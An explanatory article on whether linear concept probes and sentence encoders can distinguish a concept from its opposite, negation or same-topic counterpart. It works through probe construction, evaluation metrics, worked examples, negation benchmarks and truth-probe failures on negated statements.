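# Can linear concept probes tell a concept from its opposite?

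## What a linear concept probe measures, and what counts as an opposite

A linear concept probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a larger neural network computes while processing an input and combines them into a single score for a chosen concept, such as positive sentiment, truth, or harmful intent. An input that scores above a cut-off counts as an instance of the concept. Probes take very little extra compute because the network computes those numbers anyway, which makes them attractive as safety filters for language models. A known weakness is that a probe can separate a concept from unrelated text almost perfectly and still give a high score to the concept's opposite. For example, a detector for text endorsing violence can also flag text condemning it.

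The method dates from about 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks and called these classifiers probes. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in the network without changing it. Their probes predicted the same categories the network had learned to recognise. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the method to any concept for which someone can collect examples. To get a probe for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then fits a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets.

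### From a text to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Their length varies by model; *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined one with 2,304 numbers per token. An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, usually from a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. The difference between activations and embeddings hardly matters for a linear probe, since both are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

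To probe activations, researchers must choose a layer and a way to combine the token vectors into one vector per text. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses the final token's vector. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens, and *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) takes each coordinate's largest value across the first 64 tokens.

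A linear concept probe is specific to the layer it was fitted at, because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Henry compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which the concept takes shape. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, where 1 would mean no turning and 0 a right angle. Some of this turning is probably noise, because early layers give poor estimates, but where separation peaks, independent estimates of the same direction agreed at about 0.97.

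### From a vector to a score and a decision

A linear probe has one weight per coordinate. It multiplies each coordinate of the vector by its weight and adds up the results. For an input $x$ with vector $h(x)$, the score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$$

The weights $w$ form a vector called the concept direction. If $w$ has length 1, the score $s(x)$ is how far $h(x)$ lies along that direction. To turn the score into a decision, the builder picks a threshold $\tau$ and flags $x$ whenever $s(x) > \tau$.

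There are two common ways to find the weights. The simpler one is the mean difference. Take a set of positive examples, which express the concept, and a set of negative examples, which do not. Average the vectors in each set and subtract:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The usual threshold is halfway between the mean scores of the two sets, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. The labels alone decide which way the direction points, so swapping them turns the probe into a detector for the other class. This can happen by accident. In the dataset Henry used, about 72% of the pairs for "exfiltration" (smuggling data out of a system) originally had reversed labels, and he had to extract that concept again.

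The other common method is logistic regression, which fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Because every training example contributes to this loss, logistic regression can separate the classes better than the mean difference when the two class means are a poor guide to where the classes divide, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also uses an intermediate method, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This gives less weight to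 directions in which examples vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label.

All of these methods produce probes with the same linear form but use different objectives to select the weights, as *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) notes of its own trained probes. Their only input is two sets of labelled examples, so the weights can use any difference between the sets, whether or not it is the one the builder intended. With thousands of coordinates and few examples, there is always some difference that separates them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object in an image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Logistic regression separated all 148 training sets without an error, so only scores on new examples are informative.

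### Measuring how well the scores separate

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with half credit for ties. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

Chance is a weak baseline, however. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compared its activation probes with a second classifier trained on surface metadata about each example. The best probe reached 0.97, 17 points above that classifier, so most of the improvement over chance did not require the model's activations.

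AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new dataset were ten points higher than in the old one, AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold could flag everything. Evaluating the probe's decisions therefore requires two other numbers, both of which depend on the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positive examples that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags, which Schwarz, writing about filters that block requests, calls the false-block rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves one unchanged.

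Pair ranking is the share of matched pairs in which the positive text scores higher than its partner, with ties again counting as half. The texts in each pair are alike in topic and wording except for the part that decides the label. AUROC compares every positive with every negative, regardless of pairing. Pair ranking can therefore be high while AUROC is mediocre and no single threshold separates positives from negatives well, as Schwarz points out. The example below includes such a case.

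### Four things to test a concept against

All of these measures need negative examples, and "not the concept" can mean at least four things. If the concept is endorsement of violence, for example, a positive example is "The fans were right to beat the referee."

| Tested against | Example | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pole | "It was shameful of the fans to beat the referee." | The stance is the contrary one |
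| Negated counterpart | "The fans were not right to beat the referee." | One added word |
| Same-topic harmless counterpart | "Police are asking why the fans beat the referee." | No endorsement; subject and several words remain |
| Absence class | "The library opens at ten on Sundays." | Subject, wording and stance |

The opposite pole and the negated counterpart are the same for some words and different for others. Somebody who is not alive is dead, but water that is not hot may be lukewarm, and a person who denies that the fans were right may still stop short of calling them shameful. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes opposites without degrees, opposites with degrees, and the middle ground between the latter. It also lists several ways of negating without "not", including prefixes ("impossible"), words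 of exclusion ("besides") and verbs with a negative meaning ("refuse", "deny", "fail"). A test set made entirely by inserting "not" covers only a small part of this range.

For a safety filter, the most important counterpart to harmful text is harmless text on the same topic. In Schwarz's example, analysing a malicious program during an authorised incident response and adapting it for unauthorised deployment involve much the same technical vocabulary but call for opposite decisions. He adds that the right decision may depend partly on facts missing from the text, such as whether the person really has authorisation, which a probe on the text's activations cannot detect.

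The absence class is the easiest to collect, and work on concept probes has used it from early on. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested for the concept "snake" by comparing images from 17 snake categories with an equal number of random images without snakes. They took a clean separation as evidence that the network had learned the concept. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since snake photos also differ from random photos in many other ways.

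To measure the problem, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe for a concept, such as horses, and collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly classified as containing one. They then fitted a second probe using those false positives as its positive examples, so its training data contained no horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

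The four categories overlap somewhat. A condemnation of violence is also a harmless text about violence, and a neutral police report neither endorses nor condemns violence, so it could count as an on-topic example of absence. It matters which comparison a reported number comes from, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, Schwarz's harm probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad harmful and harmless requests, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on matched ones.

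### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers. Coordinate 1 is topic, which is high when the text is about violence. Coordinate 2 is stance, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. Texts that endorse violence average (4, 1), texts that condemn it average (4, −1), and unrelated texts average (0, 0). Individual texts vary around these averages with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate.

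A builder who trains against unrelated text gets the mean difference (4, 1) − (0, 0) = (4, 1). Dividing by its length, √17 ≈ 4.12, gives a direction of length 1. The mean scores along it are:

- endorsing text: (4·4 + 1·1) / 4.12 = 4.12
- condemning text: (4·4 − 1·1) / 4.12 = 3.64
- unrelated text: 0

Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference between two randomly chosen scores has a standard deviation of 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. The mean scores of endorsing and unrelated text differ by 4.12, almost six times that, so the AUROC is almost exactly 1. The means of endorsing and condemning text differ by 0.49, about 0.69 times that standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75. With a threshold of 2.06, midway between the endorsing and unrelated means, the probe flags 99.9% of condemning text.

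A different fitting method would not keep the probe from flagging condemning text. Since the noise is equal in all directions, the mean difference is already the best direction for separating endorsing from unrelated text, and logistic regression with enough data would find the same one. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem either. The threshold must be at most 3.30 to catch 95% of endorsing text, and at 3.30 the probe still flags about 75% of condemning text.

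Pair ranking can make this same probe look excellent. If each endorsing text is paired with a condemning text about the same incident, and both have exactly the same topic coordinate, topic cancels within the pair. Only stance is left, and the endorsing text scores higher in about 99.8% of pairs. AUROC over the whole collection is still about 0.75, because topic noise between different incidents obscures the small stance signal.

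Training against condemning text instead gives a mean difference of (4, 1) − (4, −1) = (0, 2), or (0, 1) at length 1, so topic no longer affects the score. Endorsing text averages 1 and condemning text −1, and the AUROC between them is about 0.998. But the midpoint threshold is 0, which is also the average score of unrelated text, so a probe for endorsements of violence would flag half of all unrelated text, such as library notices.

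The table below includes a probe that mixes the two kinds of negatives, and a direction chosen by hand at right angles to the line between the two negative averages. It also adds neutral reports of violence, a class that none of the four probes used, with an assumed average of (4, 0).

| Probe (direction, midpoint threshold) | Endorsing flagged | Condemning flagged | Unrelated flagged | Neutral reports flagged |
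|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference against unrelated text: (0.97, 0.24), 2.06 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Mean difference against condemning text: (0, 1), 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean difference against an equal mix of both: (0.8, 0.6), 2.55 | 99.4% | 54% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| Chosen by hand: (0.24, 0.97), 0.97 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 50% |

A linear probe can exclude both condemning and unrelated text here, so linearity isn't the obstacle. The mean difference doesn't find such a probe, even when the training set includes both kinds of negatives, because it averages them into a single point between the two, where there are no texts. Logistic regression on the same mix should come closer. The hand-picked direction passes both tests but puts neutral reports on the threshold.

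A probe's measurement thus depends on its negative class as much as on its positive one. "Endorses violence, as opposed to having nothing to do with violence" and "endorses violence, as opposed to condemning it" are different quantities, and here their directions are about 76 degrees apart. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) treats a concept vector as a relation between two concepts. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Walker's method produced a vector from 7 to 0 that resembled the one from 9 to 0 and differed clearly from the one from 6 to 0. Kim and colleagues had already offered a "relative" version of their method in 2017 for telling apart concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose vectors largely overlap when the probes are trained against random images.

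The two-coordinate example greatly simplifies a language model, but a measurement in real models points the same way. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues observe that a label such as "positive sentiment" doesn't specify the comparison. "This film is wonderful" could be contrasted with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". For sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five language models, they computed one mean difference against the opposite pole and another against text that was neutral or lacked the concept. They then shifted activations by a calibrated amount along each direction and measured the change in a separately trained polarity score. The score moved by 0.294 on average along the opposite-pole direction and by 0.055 along the other, a little under a fifth as much. The corresponding fraction in the worked example is 1/4.12, or about a quarter,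 but the two are only loosely comparable. For sentiment and politics, the neutral sentences covered the same topics as the charged ones, so topic can't be what set both poles apart from the neutral text. The difference may have been the presence of an opinion.

A well-chosen negative example rules out other concepts that would fit the positive example. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested this on models that process images and text, which had to infer a visual concept from a few examples. A positive image might show a camel with a certain texture and pattern, so the concept could be the shape, the texture or the pattern. A negative image with the same texture and pattern but a rabbit's shape shows that the concept is the camel's shape. Given only the positive or only the negatives, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

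A builder can also be mistaken about which negative class the training data contain. In Henry's dataset, each negative sentence was meant to lack the concept. When 31 people rated a sample of 180 pairs, their ratings confirmed this for 14 of the 17 concepts. For moral valence, raters judged the pair valid in only 45% of ratings, and none of the ten pairs reached clean agreement, because the negative sentences were morally bad instead of neutral. Causation and deception had the same fault to a lesser degree. The probes for these three concepts still separated their classes as well as the rest, since good separates from bad at least as cleanly as from neutral. No separation score could have revealed the error, which people found only by reading the sentences.

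## Testing an embedding space on antonyms and negated sentences

Better negative examples only help if a concept and its opposite have different vectors, and there is an old reason to doubt that they do in embeddings. Embedding models learn a word's vector largely from the contexts in which the word occurs, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, trace this observation to Mohammad and colleagues (2013). "Hot" and "cold" both fit into a sentence about water, so a model that learns from context puts them close together, just as it does with synonyms.

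In 2016 Mrkšić and colleagues proposed a fix called counter-fitting, which adjusts trained word vectors to move antonyms apart and synonyms together. As Tosun and colleagues point out, the method needs an existing list of antonyms and synonyms. Because the list contains only word pairs, it doesn't directly help with phrases like "anything but warm".

Newer models still place opposites close together. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared the cosine similarities of antonym pairs and synonym pairs in models ranging from word2vec, a 2010s model, to OpenAI's commercial text embeddings, and found that the two distributions looked much alike. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran a similar test on sentences. They had a language model write sentences built around each of 1,200 words, then swapped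 one word for its antonym or added a negation. They expected these edits to move the vectors a long way, but this didn't happen in any of their models, large or small.

### High similarity does not rule out separation

These results concern similarity, and a linear probe doesn't use similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so everything the two texts share pushes it up. Suppose two opposites have the vectors (3, 0.7) and (3, −0.7), where the first coordinate is topic and the second is polarity. Then

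$$\cos = \frac{3 \cdot 3 - 0.7 \cdot 0.7}{3^2 + 0.7^2} = \frac{8.51}{9.49} \approx 0.90$$

The difference between the vectors is (0, 1.4), which normalizes to the unit axis (0, 1). One text scores 0.7 along this axis and the other scores −0.7. If the topic coordinate were 30 instead of 3, the cosine similarity between the vectors would rise to 0.999, but the two scores would not change. The scatter of scores along the axis limits the probe. The AUROC is almost 1 when the standard deviation in each group is 0.2, and about 0.92 when it is 0.7.

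Similarity search can fail in the same space. If we add a third coordinate for wording, a query might be (3, 0.7, 0), a text with the opposite meaning in nearly the same words (3, −0.7, 0), and a paraphrase in different words (3, 0.7, 2). The opposite has a cosine of 0.90 with the query and the paraphrase only 0.84, so a search returns the opposite first. On the polarity axis, however, the paraphrase scores 0.7 and the opposite −0.7. Since neither result can be predicted from the other, a detector that looks for texts similar to stored examples needs a different test from one that projects texts onto an axis.

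### Axes between antonyms

There is good evidence that such axes exist for single words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied a language model's embedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector for each token before any layer processes it. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise, they took ten antonym pairs with related meanings. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. The resulting axis is close to a mean difference with the opposite pole as the negative class. They computed the cosine between each axis and the vectors of 301 words, and compared these cosines with ratings of the same words from an online survey of 1,750 people.

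In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. These correlations are substantial, given that each word had only about 24 raters per scale and that people disagree about how kind a word like "winter" is, but they are well short of what a detector needs. An axis with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings, so someone building a detector can't assume that an axis works because a neighbouring one does.

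The 28 axes are substantially correlated. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' scores, compared with about 11% if the axes were unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good, much as it does in human ratings, and the other two roughly matched vibrancy and activity. An axis for "cruel" will therefore partly measure "bad", and may give a fairly high score to words that are unpleasant but not cruel.

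This overlap also affects the model's choices. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's vector along one axis, by 35% of its length, then had the model choose between the two poles of another scale. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. But when they forced the axes apart with a transformation that removes correlations between coordinates, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%.

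There seems to be no comparable axis for oppositeness in general. Luisto subtracted the vectors within each word pair and trained a logistic regression to tell antonym differences from synonym differences. Accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all five models. One likely reason is that the step from kind to cruel points in a different direction from the step from hot to cold. Another is that, if the order of the words within a pair is arbitrary, each difference is as likely to occur with its sign reversed. Both classes then lie symmetrically around zero, and no linear rule can separate them. A small neural network, which can learn a nonlinear boundary, reached 0.85 on unseen words with OpenAI's larger embedding model.

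Antonymy is much easier to detect when a language model reads both words together. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put word pairs into short neutral sentences and trained linear probes to sort them into synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. No word occurred in both the training and the test set. Antonymy was the easiest of the four relations to detect in every model. At the best layer, the probes recognised 68% of antonym pairs in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 49%, 54% and 74% of synonym pairs. In the later layers, however, synonym and antonym pairs had nearly the same cosine similarities, apart from a slight difference that reappeared at the end of Llama. The results probably differ from Luisto's because the model's layers had already compared the two words before the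 probe read the activations.

A detector needs to identify which pole a text expresses, but these probes identify only whether two words are opposites. They are also sensitive to phrasing. When Diera and Scherp used a sentence template absent from the probes' training data, average accuracy over Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although accuracy at the best layer held up.

### Why words are easier than sentences

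In an embedding matrix, "guilty" has the same vector in "guilty" and "not guilty". Suppose a sentence's vector were the sum of its words' vectors. Along a probe's axis for guilt, suppose also that "guilty" contributes $g$, "innocent" contributes $-g$, "not" contributes $n$, and the remaining words contribute nothing.

| Sentence | Should score | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| I am guilty | high | $g$ |
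| I am not innocent | high | $-g + n$ |
| I am innocent | low | $-g$ |
| I am not guilty | low | $g + n$ |

The scores of the two guilty sentences add up to $n$, and so do the scores of the two innocent ones. If both guilty sentences were above a threshold and both innocent ones below it, the sums would differ, so no threshold separates them, whatever the weights.

Such a probe can still get three of the four right. With $n = -2g$, "not guilty" scores $-g$, the same as "innocent", but "not innocent" scores $-3g$, the lowest of the four. The probe would therefore pass a test that included only negations like "not guilty", even though it only treats "not" as a word that lowers the score. Passing all four requires an encoder that has already combined the negation with the word it negates.

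### How sentence encoders do on this test

In *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) present SemAntoNeg, a benchmark built from groups of four sentences. They took sentences in the style of film subtitles from a paraphrase corpus, kept those with "not" and an adjective, and generated the other three versions by looking up an antonym and deleting the negation. After manual checks, they had 788 groups. Each sentence in a group serves once as the input, with the other three as options, which makes 3,152 items. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". An encoder's answer is correct if the true paraphrase has the highest cosine similarity with the input. Random guessing would get 33.3% of items right.

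Vahtola and colleagues tested whether 114 public sentence encoders could pick out the paraphrase of an input sentence from several options. The most downloaded encoder at the time scored 1.9%, far worse than guessing. The paraphrase differs from the input in both the adjective and the negation, while each wrong option differs in only one of them. An encoder whose similarity scores mostly reflect shared words will therefore pick a sentence with the opposite meaning nearly every time.

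Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, later ran the benchmark on newer general-purpose encoders, including some built on large language models. The table shows selected results from both sets.

| Encoder | Main training or type | SemAntoNeg accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-nli-mean-tokens | inference | 93.6% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | general, large language model | 81.8% | Cao |
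| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | paraphrase | 76.1% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | general | 65.8% | Cao |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | general, large language model | 58.5% | Cao |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | general | 47.1% | Cao |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | general | 31.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | general | 1.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |

Training data seems to matter more than age or size. The best encoders were trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that negation is more prominent in such data. A large backbone doesn't guarantee a high score, since the two encoders with a 7-billion-parameter backbone scored 82% and 59%. Nor does a high score on SemAntoNeg mean an encoder is better in general. One inference-trained encoder scored 87.4% on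 it but only 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where models trained for that test exceed 90%. All the encoders in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer one would need to be run on the benchmark itself.

Encoders also have trouble with simple negations. Cao took sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether eight general-purpose encoders placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation. When people had rated the partner almost unrelated, the negation was closer 99% of the time. This is partly expected, because a negated sentence is still about the same topic as the original. Partners that people rated as near-equivalent (0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1) provide a better test, and the encoders still placed the sentence closer to its negation in about 23% of those cases. For partners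 rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time.

Raw similarity values also differ so much between encoders that a cut-off chosen for one does not work for another. The E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people considered almost unrelated, while most other encoders gave the same pairs values between 0.2 and 0.8.

### The information is often there

A low score on these tests leaves open whether polarity is missing from the vector or just has little influence on cosine similarity. Cao has some evidence for the latter. He left the encoders unchanged and gave each coordinate of the embedding its own weight. To get the weights, he used training triples of a sentence, a paraphrase and an opposite. For each coordinate $k$, he computed how much it adds to the sentence's cosine with the paraphrase minus its cosine with the opposite, and averaged this over the triples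 to get $\bar v_k$. After rescaling these averages so that the largest is 1, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a \bar v_j}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weighting favours coordinates that help. This can only stretch or shrink coordinates, so any improvement must come from information the embedding already contained.

Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg items raised the eight encoders' average accuracy from 59% to 74%, and using 1,000 items added just over one point more. Part of this gain may come from overlap between the training and test sentences, because each sentence appears in four items and a random split can put it in both sets. Weights learned from simple negations in another dataset raised accuracy on those negations from 77% to 82%, but raised SemAntoNeg accuracy by only 2.4 points. With these weights, the correlation with human similarity ratings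 fell by about one point. The re-weighting therefore helps most when its training examples contain the same kind of opposition as the test.

### Comparing a negation with a harmless edit

Adding a word to a sentence may also change its embedding regardless of what the word means. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) control for this in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* with a method called Concept Separation Curves. They inserted "not" at a random position in up to three copies of each sentence. In up to three control copies, they inserted an article ("a" or "the") instead. They then measured each copy's cosine similarity to the original and plotted one smoothed curve for the negated copies and one for the control copies. If an encoder captures negation, the control copies should stay near the original and the negated copies should be further away.

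They summarize the results with the area that the two curves share, which ranges from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical curves. If the overlap is $O$ and both kinds of copy are equally common, the best possible rule for telling them apart by similarity has an accuracy of $1 - O/2$. An overlap of 0.02 gives 99% accuracy, and an overlap of 0.95 gives 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

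| Encoder | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Short Dutch web text | Short English web text | Dutch web text, all lengths | English web text, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| fastText (Dutch) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
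| RobBERTa | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The Dutch encoder does very well on short Dutch text and fails on English, so a builder has to test in the language the detector will process. Overlap was also higher on full-length English text than on short English text, sometimes only slightly, because one extra word has less influence on a longer text. The exceptions were fastText, where overlap hardly changed, and the bottom two rows.

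TF-IDF separated the curves fairly well on skill descriptions, even though it represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and cannot link "not" to the word it negates. The separation probably arose because the Dutch word for "not" and the Dutch articles differ in frequency. Low overlap therefore shows that an encoder responds differently to the two inserted words, which it could do without representing the change in meaning. Overlap also doesn't measure which curve is closer to the original. For the Dutch fastText model on skill descriptions, the negated copies were closer.

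The MPNet result needs an independent check. Inserting a single word gave some copies a similarity near −1 to the original. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position, but that would be extreme behaviour for a sentence encoder. In Cao's tests, eight other encoders kept negated sentences at a similarity of 0.6 or more, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely an explanation.

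### Joint embeddings of images and text

Some content filters compare images with descriptions, using models such as CLIP that place images and captions in the same space. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, by Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, introduces NegBench, which tests these models on about 79,000 examples from photos, videos and medical images. In one task, the model retrieves an image from a description that mentions something absent, such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it picks the correct caption from four that differ in what they affirm or deny.

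Adding a negated object to the query made retrieval moderately worse. On a standard photo collection, the share of queries with the right image among the first five results fell by about 7 percentage points for the ordinary CLIP models. Models did much worse at choosing the correct caption. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On another photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was a pure negation. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

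Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of captions in which various objects were mentioned or negated. In CLIP, the affirmative and negated captions overlapped. ConCLIP, a variant trained to handle negation, separated them but placed the negated captions of all objects at nearly the same point, so that "no dog" and "no cat" became almost indistinguishable. A probe for negation would score very well on ConCLIP, but the embedding would be of little use for identifying the negated object. An ordinary text-only sentence encoder separated the captions by both object and negation. This fits Cao's re-weighting result that text encoders can represent negation along some direction even where similarity search fails.

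Further training on captions with negations helped. CLIP's accuracy at choosing captions rose from 39% to 54%, and that of NegCLIP, another variant, rose from 29% to 56%. In retrieval, CLIP's success on negated queries rose from 48.0% to 57.8%, but training on the original captions of the same image collection alone raised it to 54.5%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without the added negations. Some of the rest may come from the larger number of captions, since the negated set had three per image instead of one.

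### A test procedure for an embedding-based detector

1. Decide whether the detector will compare texts with stored examples or project them on an axis. Test the version that will run, with the same encoder and in the same language.
2. Collect about 200 texts that express the concept and played no part in building the detector. For each, write a paraphrase in different words, an opposite-pole version, a negated counterpart, and a negated version of the opposite ("not innocent" for "guilty"). Add a control copy with a harmless edit as long as the negation. Have someone read them all, because "not cruel" may fall short of "kind".
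3. For similarity search, count how often the paraphrase is closer to the original than the opposite is, and do the same for the negated counterpart. With 200 groups, a result of 90% is accurate to within about 4 points either way.
4. For an axis, compute the AUROC and the pair ranking separately for opposites and for negated counterparts. Check that "not innocent" scores like "guilty". Also check that the control copies keep their scores.
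5. Apply the detector's actual threshold and count how many opposites and negated counterparts it flags. A good ranking is compatible with flagging nearly all of them.
6. Repeat the test with the sentences placed inside passages as long as those the detector will meet.

If similarity search fails but the axis passes, the encoder is usable and the search needs replacing. If the axis passes on antonyms but fails on "not innocent", it is probably responding to individual words, and an encoder trained on natural language inference is a sensible one to try next. If an axis fitted directly to opposites can't separate new pairs of opposites, a different threshold won't help, and the builder needs another encoder or a nonlinear detector.

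## Testing a truth probe on negated statements

Truth is a convenient concept for studying opposites because adding "not" to a simple factual statement reverses its label. "Paris is in France" is true, so "Paris is not in France" is false. A tester can double a set of labelled statements by inserting "not" into each one and swapping its label. Researchers want truth probes mainly as lie detectors, to catch a model outputting a statement that its activations represent as false.

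Truth probes also show that training a probe against a concept's opposite isn't always enough. Early truth probes were trained to separate true statements from false ones, but they failed on negated statements because nearly all the false statements in their training data named the wrong thing ("Paris is in Japan") and very few contained a negation.

### How the failure came to light

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. The probes did well on subjects absent from their training data, which suggested that they detected something general. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reimplemented the method on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer Meta model, and added a seventh dataset about capital cities. Like the original probes, theirs were small four-layer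 neural networks, so these first results are not about linear probes.

They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the share of statements that the probes classified correctly at three late layers.

| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
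|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | Six other subjects | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Facts, negated | Six other subjects | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Facts, negated | All seven subjects, plus negated company statements | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | Six other subjects | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | Six other subjects | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated | All seven subjects, plus negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

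About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Probes trained without negations scored below that in five of six results. Adding negations about another subject to the training data helped only a little, even though these probes were also trained on the same facts in affirmative form.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate they suggest is "true and contains no negation". That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe for this property would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. A probe that reversed completely on negated facts would score about 18%, since its 82% of correct answers would all become wrong. The observed accuracy of 37 to 41% lies between 18% and 50%, so the probes were partly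 reversing.

Accuracy below 50% is also more informative than accuracy at 50%. If "not" only lowered every score below the threshold, accuracy would fall to 50% even if true negated statements still scored higher than false ones.

### Adding the opposites to the training set

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested linear probes on three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates and compared probes trained on one kind of statement with probes trained on that kind and its opposite. They used two such pairs:

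- "The city of [city] is in [country]", with the same statements negated by "not"
- "x is larger than y", with "x is smaller than y", for numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine (1,980 statements of each kind)

They then applied the probes to all their other datasets, including Spanish–English translations, claims about companies and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Both additions raised average accuracy. Most of the gain from adding the city statements came from negated translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), so the probes had mainly become better at handling "not".

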